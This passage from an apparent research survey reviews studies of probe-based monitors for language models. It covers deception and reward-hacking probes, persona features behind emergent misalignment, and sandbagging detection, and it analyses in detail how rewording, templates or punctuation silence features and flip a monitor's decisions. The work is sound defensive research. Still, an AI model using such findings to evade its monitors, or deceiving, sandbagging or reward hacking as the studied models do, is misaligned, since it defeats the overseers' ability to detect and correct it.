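The table gives the AUROC of logistic regressions. For the two right-hand columns, the researchers trained a new probe on half of each test set and tested it on the other half. This probe read the model's state after a follow-up question asking whether its last response was deceptive, with "No" already filled in as the answer.

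| What the model lies about | Dense | SAE | Dense, trained on the same set | SAE, trained on the same set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itself, such as whether it is human, on instruction | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| The answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

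The right-hand columns are more encouraging for SAEs. When a probe is trained on examples of the same kind of lie, using SAE features lowers AUROC by at most 0.03. Without such examples, both kinds of probe perform close to chance or worse on three of the four datasets. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that SAE features may help when the model lies under pressure from a harmful request, but on the last dataset the SAE version had a lower AUROC for all seven types of probe they tried.

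On another model, Mistral Small 3.1, a dense probe had an AUROC of 0.84 on the first set but 0.13 on the last, where it mostly rated honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Reversing its output would raise the AUROC on the last set to 0.87 but lower it to 0.16 on the first. An operator would need to know in advance which kind of lie to expect to decide whether to reverse the output.

More varied training data did not solve this. Moustafa and colleagues trained probes on fabrications, omissions or exaggerations alone, on all three together, and without DolusChat. The mixture was not the best choice for any test set. They used that mixture to compare SAE and dense probes, so both may have performed worse than they could have.

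### Features that look like deception

An operator could skip training a probe and pick features whose labels mention deception. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma et al., 2025) tested such features in a hidden-role game. The model receives a transcript in which it secretly leads one side and the other players demand to know which side it is on. An honest answer would probably lose the game. All 38 models tested lied at least once.

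In the Gemma Scope SAE examined, features with automatic labels such as "deception and betrayal" were inactive during most of the lies, and only a secrecy feature was reliably active. Turning more than 100 deception-related features up or down in Llama 3.3 70B did not stop the model from lying, although doing the same to a banana feature stopped it from mentioning bananas. The inactive features matter more for a monitor than the failed steering, because a feature could indicate lying without controlling it. These results are preliminary, with 2 to 30 games per model.

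Choosing features from labelled examples has a different weakness, because the features may reflect an incidental difference between the examples. The same team gave Llama models 149 prompts that tempted them to trade on inside information, then ranked features by the difference in mean strength between responses in which the model made the trade and responses in which it refused. The top features separated the two groups well, but they had labels such as "securities market regulation" and "trade execution code patterns". They may therefore detect trading in general, and a probe built on them might also flag lawful trades.

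Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested for this kind of error directly. They selected features that were more active on reasoning than on other text, then inserted a few of the words associated with each feature into text without reasoning. This activated 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the model, layer and dataset. They did not study deception, but the selection method is the same, so a deception probe built this way might respond to words like "secret" and "cover up", even in an honest summary of a spy novel.

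### Learning from one to ten cases

Confirmed misbehaviour may be rare because training has mostly removed it, or because a model misbehaves only when it expects not to be caught, but ordinary answers are plentiful in both cases. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) tested whether many negatives can make up for having only 1 to 10 positives. They used spam emails on Gemma 2 9B, with 1,750 negatives, and MASK on Llama 3.3 70B, with 340 negatives. They kept only cases where the model seemed to know the right answer, so that a probe could not succeed just by detecting mistakes.

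The table shows the average gain for the five best probes from training them on all the negatives instead of on equal numbers of positives and negatives. Recall is measured at a 1% false positive rate.

| Test | Positives | AUROC | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 1–10 | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| MASK | 1–10 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
| Spam emails | 50–150 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| MASK | 50–150 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
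| Text-message spam, trained on emails | 1–10 | +0.012 | −0.031 |
| Text-message spam, trained on emails | 50–150 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

Extra negative examples clearly help when positive ones are scarce, but they do not reliably help on a new kind of message. A probe trained on ordinary answers from one source may learn what is normal there but little about what is normal elsewhere. The MASK result also depends on labels that may partly reflect role play, as Smith and colleagues warn.

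The SAE probe in this study keeps 1,024 features, so it is not sparse, though it selects them in the same way as the probes of Kantamneni and colleagues. Tyagi and Heimersheim note that normalising features before ranking them improved probes with fewer than 32 features in that earlier work, so a monitor built on a handful of features should probably do the same.

For the five best probes, doubling the number of positive examples with ones written by GPT-4o-mini raised AUROC by 0.026, about as much as doubling it with real ones. Increasing the positives to 10 or 20 times the original number made most probes worse, apparently because they learned the style of the synthetic emails, but SAE probes kept improving on emails. This result favours SAE features, but spam is a familiar concept that a language model can easily write more examples of, and a new form of misbehaviour may not be.

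Selecting ten features from so few cases is harder than fitting a probe. Suppose one confirmed incident activates 1,000 features, each of which is also active in 5% of ordinary answers. Any of the 1,000 could be the relevant one. If incidents are unrelated apart from the misbehaviour, a second one leaves about 50 irrelevant features active in both, and a third leaves two or three. But real incidents often come from the same evaluation, with the same tools and similar instructions. Features that represent those tools and instructions are active in every incident, so adding more incidents from that evaluation doesn't rule them out. Thousands of negative examples help only if some come from the same evaluation.

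Testing is also difficult, because a probe that catches 10 out of 10 new incidents could still have a true recall as low as 74%, at 95% confidence.

### Does the model use what the probe reads?

A probe can detect a feature that does not affect the model's behaviour. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Decodability is Not Causality*, using an existing dense probe for true and false statements on Gemma 2 9B. They told the model to respond deceptively to factual claims, and it replied "True" or "False" to each.

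They ranked the 16,384 features of an SAE in two ways. One ranking used how closely each feature's direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ aligns with the probe's weights $\mathbf{w}$, measured by $|\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{d}_i|$. The other used how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" is to a small change in the feature's strength $f_i$. The top 16 features of the two rankings had only 2 in common, and the top 200 had 22. To test a set $S$ of features, the researchers subtracted its contribution from the activation $\mathbf{x}$ and let the model continue:

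$$\tilde{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{x} - \sum_{i\in S} f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

| 16 features removed | Answers that changed | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Those that contribute most to the probe's score, counting their strengths | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Those high in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Those most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Those the answer is most sensitive to | 5.4% | 0.06 |
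| Random features | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Removing the probe's entire direction changed 18.1% of answers. The features most aligned with the probe are therefore a poor guide to what drives the answer, because the alignment ranking ignores how strongly a feature is active. In the first row, 16 features chosen by a method that accounts for strength had almost the same effect as the whole direction. This is more encouraging for sparse probes, because a trained sparse probe also uses feature strengths.

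None of this made the model more honest. In a test on 800 statements, removing features high in both rankings changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 the other way, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The imbalance is partly because the model had answered "True" to 710 of the statements before the removal. Answering "True" so often also makes the model a doubtful example of deception, because a model that successfully followed the instruction to lie would have had an accuracy near zero.

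A monitor can use features that don't cause the misbehaviour, as long as they reliably accompany it. But if a feature is only a by-product, a change to the model could remove it and leave the misbehaviour intact. A reviewer would also be wrong to treat that feature's label as the reason for the model's answer.

The team also trained ordinary logistic regressions on the same task with different penalty strengths. Training accuracy was always at least 98%, but the 30 most important SAE features changed. The unpenalised probe shared about 23 of its top 30 with the weakly penalised probe (a Jaccard overlap of 0.62) and about 4 with the strongly penalised one (0.07). The list of features the probe seemed to rely on therefore depended on a setting that hardly affected training accuracy.

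The other result concerns a dense probe that detects code that cheats by hardcoding the answers to visible tests. An SAE for Qwen3-8B preserved only 26% of the difference in the probe's score between cheating and correct code. Removing features from the activation hardly changed the probe's decisions, because most of the probe's signal lay in the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct. A new probe trained on the SAE's features might find other signs of cheating, but an operator can't assume that those features explain a dense probe that already works.

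### Fine-tuned models and persona features

Researchers can get many examples of misbehaviour by fine-tuning a model to produce it. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fine-tuned two versions of each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, one on ordinary instructions and the other on examples of reward hacking. They trained SAEs on both versions' activations and a classifier to tell the versions apart, then applied the classifier to models trained on mixtures of the two datasets. Its F1 on these models ranged from 0.76 to 0.95, measured against GPT-4o's judgement of their answers.

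The monitor reads a compressed combination of SAE features at several layers, so it no longer provides a short, readable list of features. Wilhelm and colleagues compare it with judgements of the output, not with a dense probe, so their results don't show whether the SAE helped. The mixtures contain nothing that the two training models had not seen, so the test provides little evidence about new kinds of cheating. During written reasoning, the score was highest early on for Llama and late for Qwen, so a monitor that reads a fixed point in the answer would need a different point for each model.

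The best results for single features come from emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad data, such as insecure code, makes a model harmful on unrelated topics. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad code or bad advice and looked for what changed among 2.1 million SAE features:

1. Run the model before and after fine-tuning on the same 44 prompts, and rank the features by how much their average strength rises.
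2. Take the top 1,000, and add each one's direction to the original model's activations to see whether it causes misalignment.
3. Subtract the same directions from the misaligned models to see whether this suppresses it.
4. Read the text that most activates the features that pass.

Ten features remained, and the strongest was one they named "toxic persona". Its rise after fine-tuning separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in their main comparison. It also rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, whereas the team's behavioural test detected no misalignment until the share of bad data reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

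This is good evidence that one feature can carry useful information about misbehaviour, but the test compares whole models. Even when one prompt was enough to tell the models apart, the test measured how much more active the feature was than in the original model on that prompt, so a runtime monitor would have to run both models. The feature also responds to jailbreaks that assign the model a persona and to quotations from morally questionable characters, so an alarm based on its raw activation would probably flag many novelists.

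One feature may not cover every case. Obviously bad advice tended to activate features for sarcasm, while subtly bad advice activated one for understatement. OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, describes an "assistant persona" feature that weakens in misaligned models. Strengthening it brought the misalignment score below 1%. A monitor could watch for its absence, but an inactive feature is much harder to interpret on a given token than an active one.

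For now, these persona features are better suited to checking a model before release than to monitoring it at runtime. A company could run each newly fine-tuned model and the original on a fixed set of prompts, compare how strongly a few of these features activate in each, and investigate any increase in the fine-tuned model.

In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) used dense probes to judge single answers across fine-tuned models, which is closer to what a runtime monitor does. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad data and trained a probe on each resulting model to separate its harmful answers from its harmless ones. Each probe had an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.95 on its own model. When they applied each probe to the other five models, all 30 probe-model pairs did better than chance.

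Some of this transfer may come from the questions, because all six models answered the same 350. A probe could do better than chance on another model by recognising topics that tend to draw harmful answers. Testing on new questions as well as new models would settle this. A shared dense direction also doesn't imply that the models share a short list of SAE features, and Weckauff and colleagues did not look for one.

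In the same study, the models trained on insecure code, security advice and legal advice always chose the description of an aligned AI as the one that fitted them, although they often gave harmful answers. The direction for harmful behaviour was nearly perpendicular to the direction for describing oneself as misaligned, and probes for one did not reliably detect the other. A feature that tracks whether a model describes itself as misaligned could therefore fail to activate when the model gives harmful advice.

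## Why does a sparse monitor fail when its inputs change?

A monitor's weights stay fixed while it runs, so the same request can get a different score only if the strengths of its features change. Putting the request into a template, pasting it below an email or mistyping a word can easily change them. This could be one reason sparse probes fell further behind dense ones on new jailbreaks than on familiar prompts.

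### How a change flips a decision

Let $z_j$ be the strength of feature $j$ on the original request and $z'_j$ its strength on the changed one. The constant in the score cancels, which leaves

$$s' - s = \sum_j w_j\,(z'_j - z_j)$$

If the monitor judged the original request correctly, its margin is the distance from the score $s$ to the threshold $t$, which is $s-t$ for a harmful request and $t-s$ for a harmless one. The decision becomes wrong when the sum moves the score towards the threshold by more than the margin. This holds exactly for any linear probe, including a dense one.

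Suppose a harmful request activates five features, which add 1.2, 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 to the monitor's score. With a constant term of zero, the score is 4.0, which is 1.5 above the threshold of 2.5. If the same request arrives in a new format that doesn't activate the first two features, the score falls by 2.2 to 1.8, and the monitor misses the request.

The monitor would still catch this request if any one feature failed to activate, since the largest contributes only 1.2. But losing any of six of the ten possible pairs, or any three features, would lower the score by more than 1.5, and the monitor would miss the request. A reviewer who later examined a request missed because two features were inactive would find three sensible features at their usual strengths and no sign that the other two should have been active.

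The thresholds inside many SAEs make such losses more abrupt. In a Gemma Scope SAE, a feature with a threshold of 3 and a raw value of 3.1 has a strength of 3.1. If a change in wording lowers the raw value to 2.9, the strength drops to zero and the feature contributes nothing to the monitor's score. A dense probe has no such jumps, because a small change in the activation changes its score by a proportionally small amount.

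### When do more features help?

Using more features protects a monitor if they fail independently. In the example, if each of the five features has a 10% chance of not activating on a reworded request, the monitor misses about 5% of such requests. If 50 features contributed 0.08 each instead, the total would still be 4.0, but the monitor would miss a request only if at least 19 features failed to activate, which has a chance of about one in 7 million.

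If a new format silences all the features together 10% of the time, the monitor misses 10% of requests with 5 features or with 50. Most real changes probably lie between these extremes. Let $C$ be the total contribution of $k$ equally important features, $v$ the standard deviation of the share that each one loses, and $\rho$ the correlation between any two features' losses. The standard deviation of the total loss is then

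$$C\,v\,\sqrt{\frac{1+(k-1)\rho}{k}}$$

A 10% chance of silence gives $v = 0.3$. With $C = 4$, the total loss varies as follows around its average of 0.4.

| Features | Standard deviation, independent losses | Standard deviation, correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| 50 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| 500 | 0.05 | 0.66 |

If the shifts in different features have a correlation of 0.3, going from 5 features to 50 makes the probe slightly more stable, and going from 50 to 500 makes almost no difference. A dense probe can therefore be unstable even with thousands of coordinates, because a change of format can move many of them together.

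Near-copies of a feature add little protection, since whatever makes one inactive will usually make the others inactive too. A feature that activates when another doesn't is much more useful. In a dictionary with absorption, for example, a probe that reads both "weapons" and "explosives" can still respond to "grenade" when the "weapons" feature is inactive. It is harder to protect a monitor against people who search for wording that keeps its features inactive than against any of these accidental changes.

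### Does a feature respond to paraphrases?

The example's 10% chance that a feature fails to activate is realistic for common features. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) defines a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it activates on text similar to text known to activate it. A feature's label contains no information about the cases the feature misses.

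To measure a feature's sensitivity, researchers collected 15 short passages that activated it, asked GPT-4.1-mini to write 10 new ones like them, and counted how many of the new passages activated the feature. They gave GPT-4.1-mini only the passages, not a description of the feature, because a poor description could have made a sensitive feature look insensitive.

In an SAE with about a million features for Gemma 2 2B, the study found 1,347 features whose descriptions predicted their activity well. Of these, 82 (6%) activated on at most half of the new passages, and 23 on at most a fifth. Poor passages do not seem to explain these failures, since human raters judged 79% of the passages that failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of actual examples.

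Ten features drawn at random from those with good descriptions would have a 47% chance of including at least one with a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, meaning it misses at least half of its cases. A selection method should do better than a random draw, because such a feature also predicts the label less well. But the method can only penalise misses that occur in the training data.

Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. If a request should activate ten features and each activates independently, all ten will activate 48% of the time at a sensitivity of 0.93 and 22% of the time at 0.86. SAEs with more active features per token had higher sensitivity.

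These averages may be too favourable for safety work. Tian and colleagues left out features with fewer than 15 examples in 2 million tokens and those that needed more context than a short passage provides. In the million-feature SAEs, these filters removed 79% of the features, which could easily include one for a rare harm.

### Six changes to the same request

Mei and Ma tested how sparse features and a safety classifier change when a request stays the same but its surroundings or details change. They first ran 1,000 everyday prompts through 27 public SAEs for eight language models. They then altered each prompt in six ways and compared the features active at the last token of the original text before and after each change.

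For the safety test, Mei and Ma trained logistic regressions with an elastic net on SAE features from Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B, using 1,200 prompts, half of them harmful. The classifiers had 415 and 862 non-zero weights. They fixed these weights and a threshold meant to flag at most 5% of harmless prompts, then changed the test prompts in the same six ways. The table shows how many active features stopped activating, averaged over the 27 SAEs, and how many of each classifier's decisions changed.

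| Change | Active features that fell silent | Decisions changed, Gemma | Decisions changed, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated text before the request | 47% | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| A competing but harmless task before it | 49% | 5.6% | 9.5% |
| An instruction to restate and answer it | 45% | 6.6% | 7.8% |
| A label or template around it | 48% | 8.0% | 6.9% |
| Extra punctuation | 19% | 4.2% | 7.1% |
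| A minor word replaced, such as a name | 13% | 4.6% | 5.5% |

Changing the prompts barely affected AUROC, but it changed between 4.2% and 9.5% of the monitor's decisions. For Gemma, AUROC was 0.941 on unchanged prompts and 0.926 to 0.938 on changed ones. For Llama, it was 0.919 on unchanged prompts and 0.906 to 0.923 on changed ones.

Some of the changed decisions corrected earlier mistakes. The test prompts were also difficult for these classifiers, which missed 23% and 33% of the harmful ones before any change. Many requests in ordinary traffic score far below the threshold, so a smaller share of decisions would probably change there.

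The number of features that change is a poor predictor of how much the classifier's margin falls. On Llama, the competing task reduced the average margin by 0.49 and extra punctuation reduced it by 0.46, although punctuation deactivated far fewer features. Stronger changes did not reliably reduce the margin further either. When three of the changes were tested at four strengths each, the margin shrank steadily with strength for only 16% to 29% of the prompts that the classifier had originally judged correctly.

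### Twenty features out of hundreds

A small set of features accounted for much of the change in each classifier's score. For each prompt and type of change, Mei and Ma chose up to 20 features whose strengths changed a lot and in a consistent direction, without looking at the classifier's weights. On new variants of the same change, these features accounted for 43% of the total absolute contribution for Gemma and 56% for Llama. Resetting them to their original strengths reversed about 72% of the classifiers' errors on changed prompts.

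Choosing the 20 features by their weighted contributions raised these shares to 94% and 92%. Such high shares are less surprising given that only about 50 or 60 features are active on a typical token in these SAEs. At most about 120 features can therefore differ between two versions of a prompt, and many of those have no weight in the classifier. A probe with 862 weights depends on far fewer features in any one decision, so averaging protects it less than the number of weights suggests.

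Reading only the features with the largest weights would also mislead an auditor. On average, these features contributed about half as much to the change as the 20 features chosen for their movement. A feature with a large weight contributes nothing to the change if its strength stays the same.

The remaining margin predicts which cases will fail much better than the amount of change in the selected features does. Mei and Ma estimated the average remaining margin from five variants of each prompt, then counted errors on ten others. Reviewing the 20% of Gemma cases with the smallest remaining margin caught 94% of the errors. Reviewing the 20% whose selected features had changed most caught 19%, which is no better than choosing at random. The margin can't be used as a live alarm, because calculating it requires the correct label. But an operator can use it before deployment by putting labelled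 prompts into the formats customers use and checking which ones end up near the threshold.

The study has no dense probe for comparison, so it doesn't show that SAE features caused the instability. A dense classifier might have changed its output as often on the same prompts. Mei and Ma also didn't train a probe on only ten features. The identity suggests that such a probe would do worse if its features stopped activating independently, but how much worse depends on correlations they didn't report.

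### A wrong threshold or a lost ranking?

When AUROC stays stable but decisions change, the scores have often moved up or down together. In Mei and Ma's results for Gemma, for example, added context and wrappers raised scores by an average of 0.34 on harmless prompts and 0.37 on harmful ones, compared with the two small edits. Raising the threshold by about the same amount for such prompts would offset most of the shift.

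*Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) calls this a threshold shift and distinguishes it from ranking collapse, in which harmful inputs no longer score above harmless ones. Moving the threshold fixes a threshold shift but not ranking collapse, because it doesn't change the order of the scores.

If harmless requests never activated the two lost features, their scores stay the same while the score of the missed harmful request in the worked example falls to 1.8. A harmless request that scores 2.0 in both formats now ranks above it, so any threshold low enough to catch the harmful request would also flag the harmless one.

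A threshold set on one group of prompts can produce many more false alarms on another. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set the thresholds of dense probes on four chat models to flag 5% of the harmless prompts in a curated set of instructions. The same thresholds flagged 12% to 20% of real users' harmless prompts in one collection and 15% to 26% in another. Only 200 curated prompts were available for setting the threshold, but chance alone would rarely have pushed the rate above 9%.

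Setting the threshold on real users' prompts brought the false positive rate back to 3–5%, but the average detection rate over 12 families of jailbreaks fell from 77–95% to 40–71%. The earlier detection rates were higher only because the monitor was raising more false alarms than intended.

When many attacks share a template, their scores cluster, so a small change in the threshold can greatly change how many of them a monitor detects. For one detector that Tehabsim and colleagues tested on Llama 2, loosening the threshold raised the false positive rate from 5.4% to 7.6% and detection of one such family of attacks from 11% to 100%.

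Zhang and colleagues found that both the thresholds and the ranking failed when they moved dense probes between two benchmarks of image-and-text requests. Thresholds meant to flag 5% of harmless cases flagged up to 79.5% on the other benchmark. Resetting them brought the false positive rate back to about 5%, but recall was then only 6% to 14%. Even the best threshold, chosen with the test labels, raised recall to no more than 15%, while probes trained on the second benchmark caught 34% to 89% of harmful cases. The transferred probes had an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.67, so no threshold could have separated harmful from harmless cases well. Dataset shortcuts were part of the cause, since images alone predicted the labels fairly well in both benchmarks.

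In another study, a new threshold was enough. *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (2026) studied probes that detect whether a prompt contains enough information to answer a question. After recalibration on some scenarios, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) on other scenarios rose to 0.898 for one model and 0.920 for the other.

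For some monitors, resetting the threshold is not enough even when AUROC is high. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) reports that a monitor for AI agents had an AUROC of 0.935 but caught only 72% of harmful cases at a threshold certified for 5% false positives. More data for setting the threshold did not solve this, because too many harmless cases scored as high as harmful ones.

An operator can tell these problems apart with labelled examples in the new format. If AUROC is still high and recall recovers once the threshold is reset to give the intended false positive rate, only the threshold was wrong. Ordinary traffic is almost enough to set the threshold, because nearly all of it is harmless, but checking recall requires harmful examples, which are the hardest to get when a format is new.

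### Can an SAE flag unfamiliar inputs?

A warning that an input is unfamiliar would let the operator send it to a slower check. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, propose an "energy score" for this, based on the idea that an SAE describes unfamiliar activations badly or needs unusual features to do so:

$$F(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{\lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2}{m} + \sum_j f_j \ln\frac{1-p_j}{p_j}$$

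The first term is the SAE's squared reconstruction error divided by its median $m$ on the training data. In the second term, $f_j$ is the strength of feature $j$ and $p_j$ is the fraction of training cases in which it was active. A feature active in 1 case in 1,000 adds about 6.9 per unit of strength, and one active half the time adds nothing. A feature that is seldom active because it represents a rare harm would also raise the score, so a high score can mean that the input is harmful, unfamiliar or both.

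In a small GPT-2 model trained only on simple stories without typos, the score distinguished text with typos in 20% of its words from clean text with an AUROC of 0.815. The Mahalanobis distance, a standard measure of how far an activation lies from the training data, scored 0.762. With typos in 80% of the words, the figures were 0.999 and 0.982. This is a favourable test because the model had never seen a typo, whereas a large commercial model has seen millions.

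The result on Llama 3.1 8B was much weaker. Suresh and colleagues used a count of additional active features to separate successful jailbreaks from failed ones, with 67.8% accuracy. Always guessing "failed" would have been right 54% of the time. The test contained only jailbreak attempts, so it did not measure the false-alarm rate on ordinary requests.

Another approach is to track which features occur together in consecutive layers. In *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, Shaheen and Mendelson (2026) removed very common features and kept the 10 strongest remaining at each layer of Gemma 2. They then counted how often each feature in one layer appeared with each feature in the next when the model read permitted text. A new text gets a high score if its feature pairs were rare in the permitted text. The method needs no examples of unfamiliar text.

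The table compares it on the 2B model with a method that fine-tunes a copy of the language model on the permitted text, then compares the probabilities the original and the copy give to a new text.

| Permitted text | Unfamiliar text | AUROC, SAE features | AUROC, fine-tuned copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.917 | 0.998 |
| Newsgroup posts | Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 0.970 | 0.999 |
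| One news category | The other categories | 0.88–0.98 | 0.73–0.82 |
| 150 kinds of user request | Other requests | 0.739 | 0.866 |

The SAE method was worse on large differences and better on news topics. It did worst on detailed user requests, which are probably the closest of these tests to a monitor's traffic. Shaheen and Mendelson attribute this to features too coarse to separate so many similar requests. The larger 9B model did better, at 0.836. Catching 95% of the film reviews also meant flagging 62% of the permitted posts.

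SAE features have also helped to detect unfamiliar images. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) compared an image's features at several layers with the average for its predicted class. On images of unfamiliar content, this method had an average AUROC of 0.924 for one classifier and 0.896 for another, compared with 0.894 and 0.893 for the best of seven existing methods. The method relies on a fixed set of classes, which a general chat service lacks.

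A simpler warning signal that needs no SAE is perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. Tehabsim and colleagues set a perplexity detector to flag about 1% of harmless prompts. On three of four models, it caught every prompt in a family of attacks with garbled endings. Across all 12 attack families, it caught an average of only 9% to 17% of prompts, because most jailbreaks are fluent text.

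Unfamiliarity scores are also poorly suited to detecting the failures that Mei and Ma observed. Adding a comma to a request or putting a label in front of it changed 4% to 8% of decisions, even though the result was still ordinary text. A general score doesn't account for the probe's weights or margin, so it can't distinguish a large change that doesn't affect the decision from a small one that reverses it.

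## Does being able to read the features make a monitor more reliable?

When a probe uses only a few features, an operator can read what each one responds to and remove those unrelated to harm. If this works, the operator could remove a shortcut without any examples of the inputs on which the shortcut fails. This has worked well when the shortcut was a single, familiar concept, but results elsewhere are mixed.

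### Removing gender from a classifier

The best result comes from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), in which Marks and colleagues trained a linear classifier on Pythia-70M to tell professors' biographies from nurses'. In the training data all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label perfectly. On a test set with equal numbers of men and women in each profession, the classifier was only 61.9% accurate.

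The researchers found 67 SAE features that strongly affected the classifier's accuracy. They read the text that most activated each one and judged 55 irrelevant to profession. Setting those 55 to zero raised accuracy to 88.5%. Retraining on the same biased data then raised it to 93.1%, about the same as a classifier trained on balanced data. Choosing the 55 features with labels from the balanced data also gave 88.5%, so human judgement did as well as the labels. The same method failed with the model's neurons because hardly any of them made sense to a reader.

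In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with a lasso, which is closer to how an operator would build a sparse probe. They ranked one layer's features by lasso weight and removed the gender-related ones by hand. The table shows accuracy on the balanced test set.

| Model | Biased classifier | Gender features removed | Removed, then retrained |
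|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 61.9% | 90.5% | 94.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 69.6% | 77.5% | 95.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.8% | 81.5% | 96.9% |

On the larger models, most of the gain came from retraining after the removal, so an operator who deletes a feature from a monitor should refit the remaining weights. Yin and colleagues report 95.0% accuracy for an ordinary sparse probe on the 9B model's SAE features. If nobody removed any features from that probe, reading the features improved accuracy by less than two percentage points.

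Gender is an easy shortcut to remove because readers recognise it and agree that it shouldn't matter, but removal is harder when the same feature also carries the signal. In *FIND* (2020), crowd workers looked at word clouds for the features of small abuse detectors and disabled an average of 12 out of 30. This unexpectedly increased gender bias on both datasets. Many of the remaining features responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women. Bias fell on most measures only after one annotator disabled every feature involving gender words, including some that also detected abuse. *ConceptGuard* (2025) reports a similar problem with SAE features for jailbreaks, whose mixed meanings make it hard to write clear safety rules.

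### Eight features, ranked by their descriptions

A language model can read the features instead. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on three tasks where SAE probes had done badly on shifted inputs. For each task, they took the eight features whose mean activation differed most between classes and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe them. OpenAI's o1 then ranked the descriptions by relevance, with instructions to rank features lower if they were likely to mislead after the shift. They then trained probes on the top-ranked feature alone, on the top two, and so on up to all eight.

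Pruning from eight features to one raised AUROC on the shifted data by 0.024 for detecting the phrase "living room" and by 0.052 for a logical entailment task. For the third task, identifying politicians, the paper's main text reports an increase of 0.077 after pruning but also says the task needs all eight features. According to the appendix and the plot caption, pruning failed on this task, so the 0.077 is almost certainly a decrease. If so, the average change across the three tasks is about zero.

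The "living room" task, whose shifted test was in French, shows why a sensible ranking may not help. The feature o1 ranked first, for "mentions of living rooms or parlors", had an AUROC of at least 0.99 in English but 0.64 in French. The feature it ranked last, for laboratory equipment, had the highest French score of the eight, 0.65, although a difference this small could easily be chance with 300 test examples. When the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, the first feature was most active on the English version and completely inactive on the French one. Its description was accurate but didn't include this limit.

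Descriptions can also be wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so anyone pruning by description would have removed it. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two more examples from Neuronpedia, a public website of feature descriptions. One feature was described as web development instructions, but it responds to the Dart programming language, and texts written to match the description did not activate it. Another was described as detecting third-person singular verbs but responded to the word "Hates" in film titles.

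An operator can catch many such errors by writing a few texts that fit each feature's description, in the languages and formats customers use, and checking whether the feature activates.

Features that look irrelevant may be the useful ones. *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (2026) examined 25 features that an existing method had selected for defending a model against jailbreaks by changing its activations. Of these, 21 responded mainly to a token's position and only four to content. Changing the 21 positional features gave nearly all of the protection against an unfamiliar jailbreak, while changing the other four did almost nothing. Someone choosing features by reading them would probably have kept only those four. This experiment steered the model and did not test detection, so positional features may be less useful in a monitor.

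### Choosing directions that transfer

Pruning can only remove features from the list that training produced. If the training data favored the wrong features, the right ones may not be on that list. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) had a language model choose from a wider set of directions, including those that training would have given little weight.

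Yoo and Skapars used principal components as their directions, not SAE features. The first principal component is the direction along which a set of activations varies most, and each later one is the direction of greatest variation perpendicular to all earlier ones. They used the first 100 components of Llama 3.1 8B's activations at layer 15, averaged over each response. They trained deception probes on 172 deceptive and 59 honest responses from role-play scenarios and tested them on three other datasets. In two, the model acts as a trader who has used inside information and either reports on the trade or answers a direct question about it. In the third, it deliberately underperforms on some tasks, which researchers call sandbagging.

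To find out whether any small set of components transfers well, they ran a search that uses labels from the test dataset:

1. Start with no components.
2. For each remaining component, add it to the set, train a probe on the role-play data, and measure its AUROC on labelled examples from the test dataset.
3. Keep the component that helps most.
4. Stop when no addition raises AUROC by more than 0.001.

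The researchers scored the result on test examples that the search had not used. The search kept 8 to 15 components on average, depending on the dataset. An operator who lacks examples of the new kind of deception could not run the search, but its result gives other methods a target.

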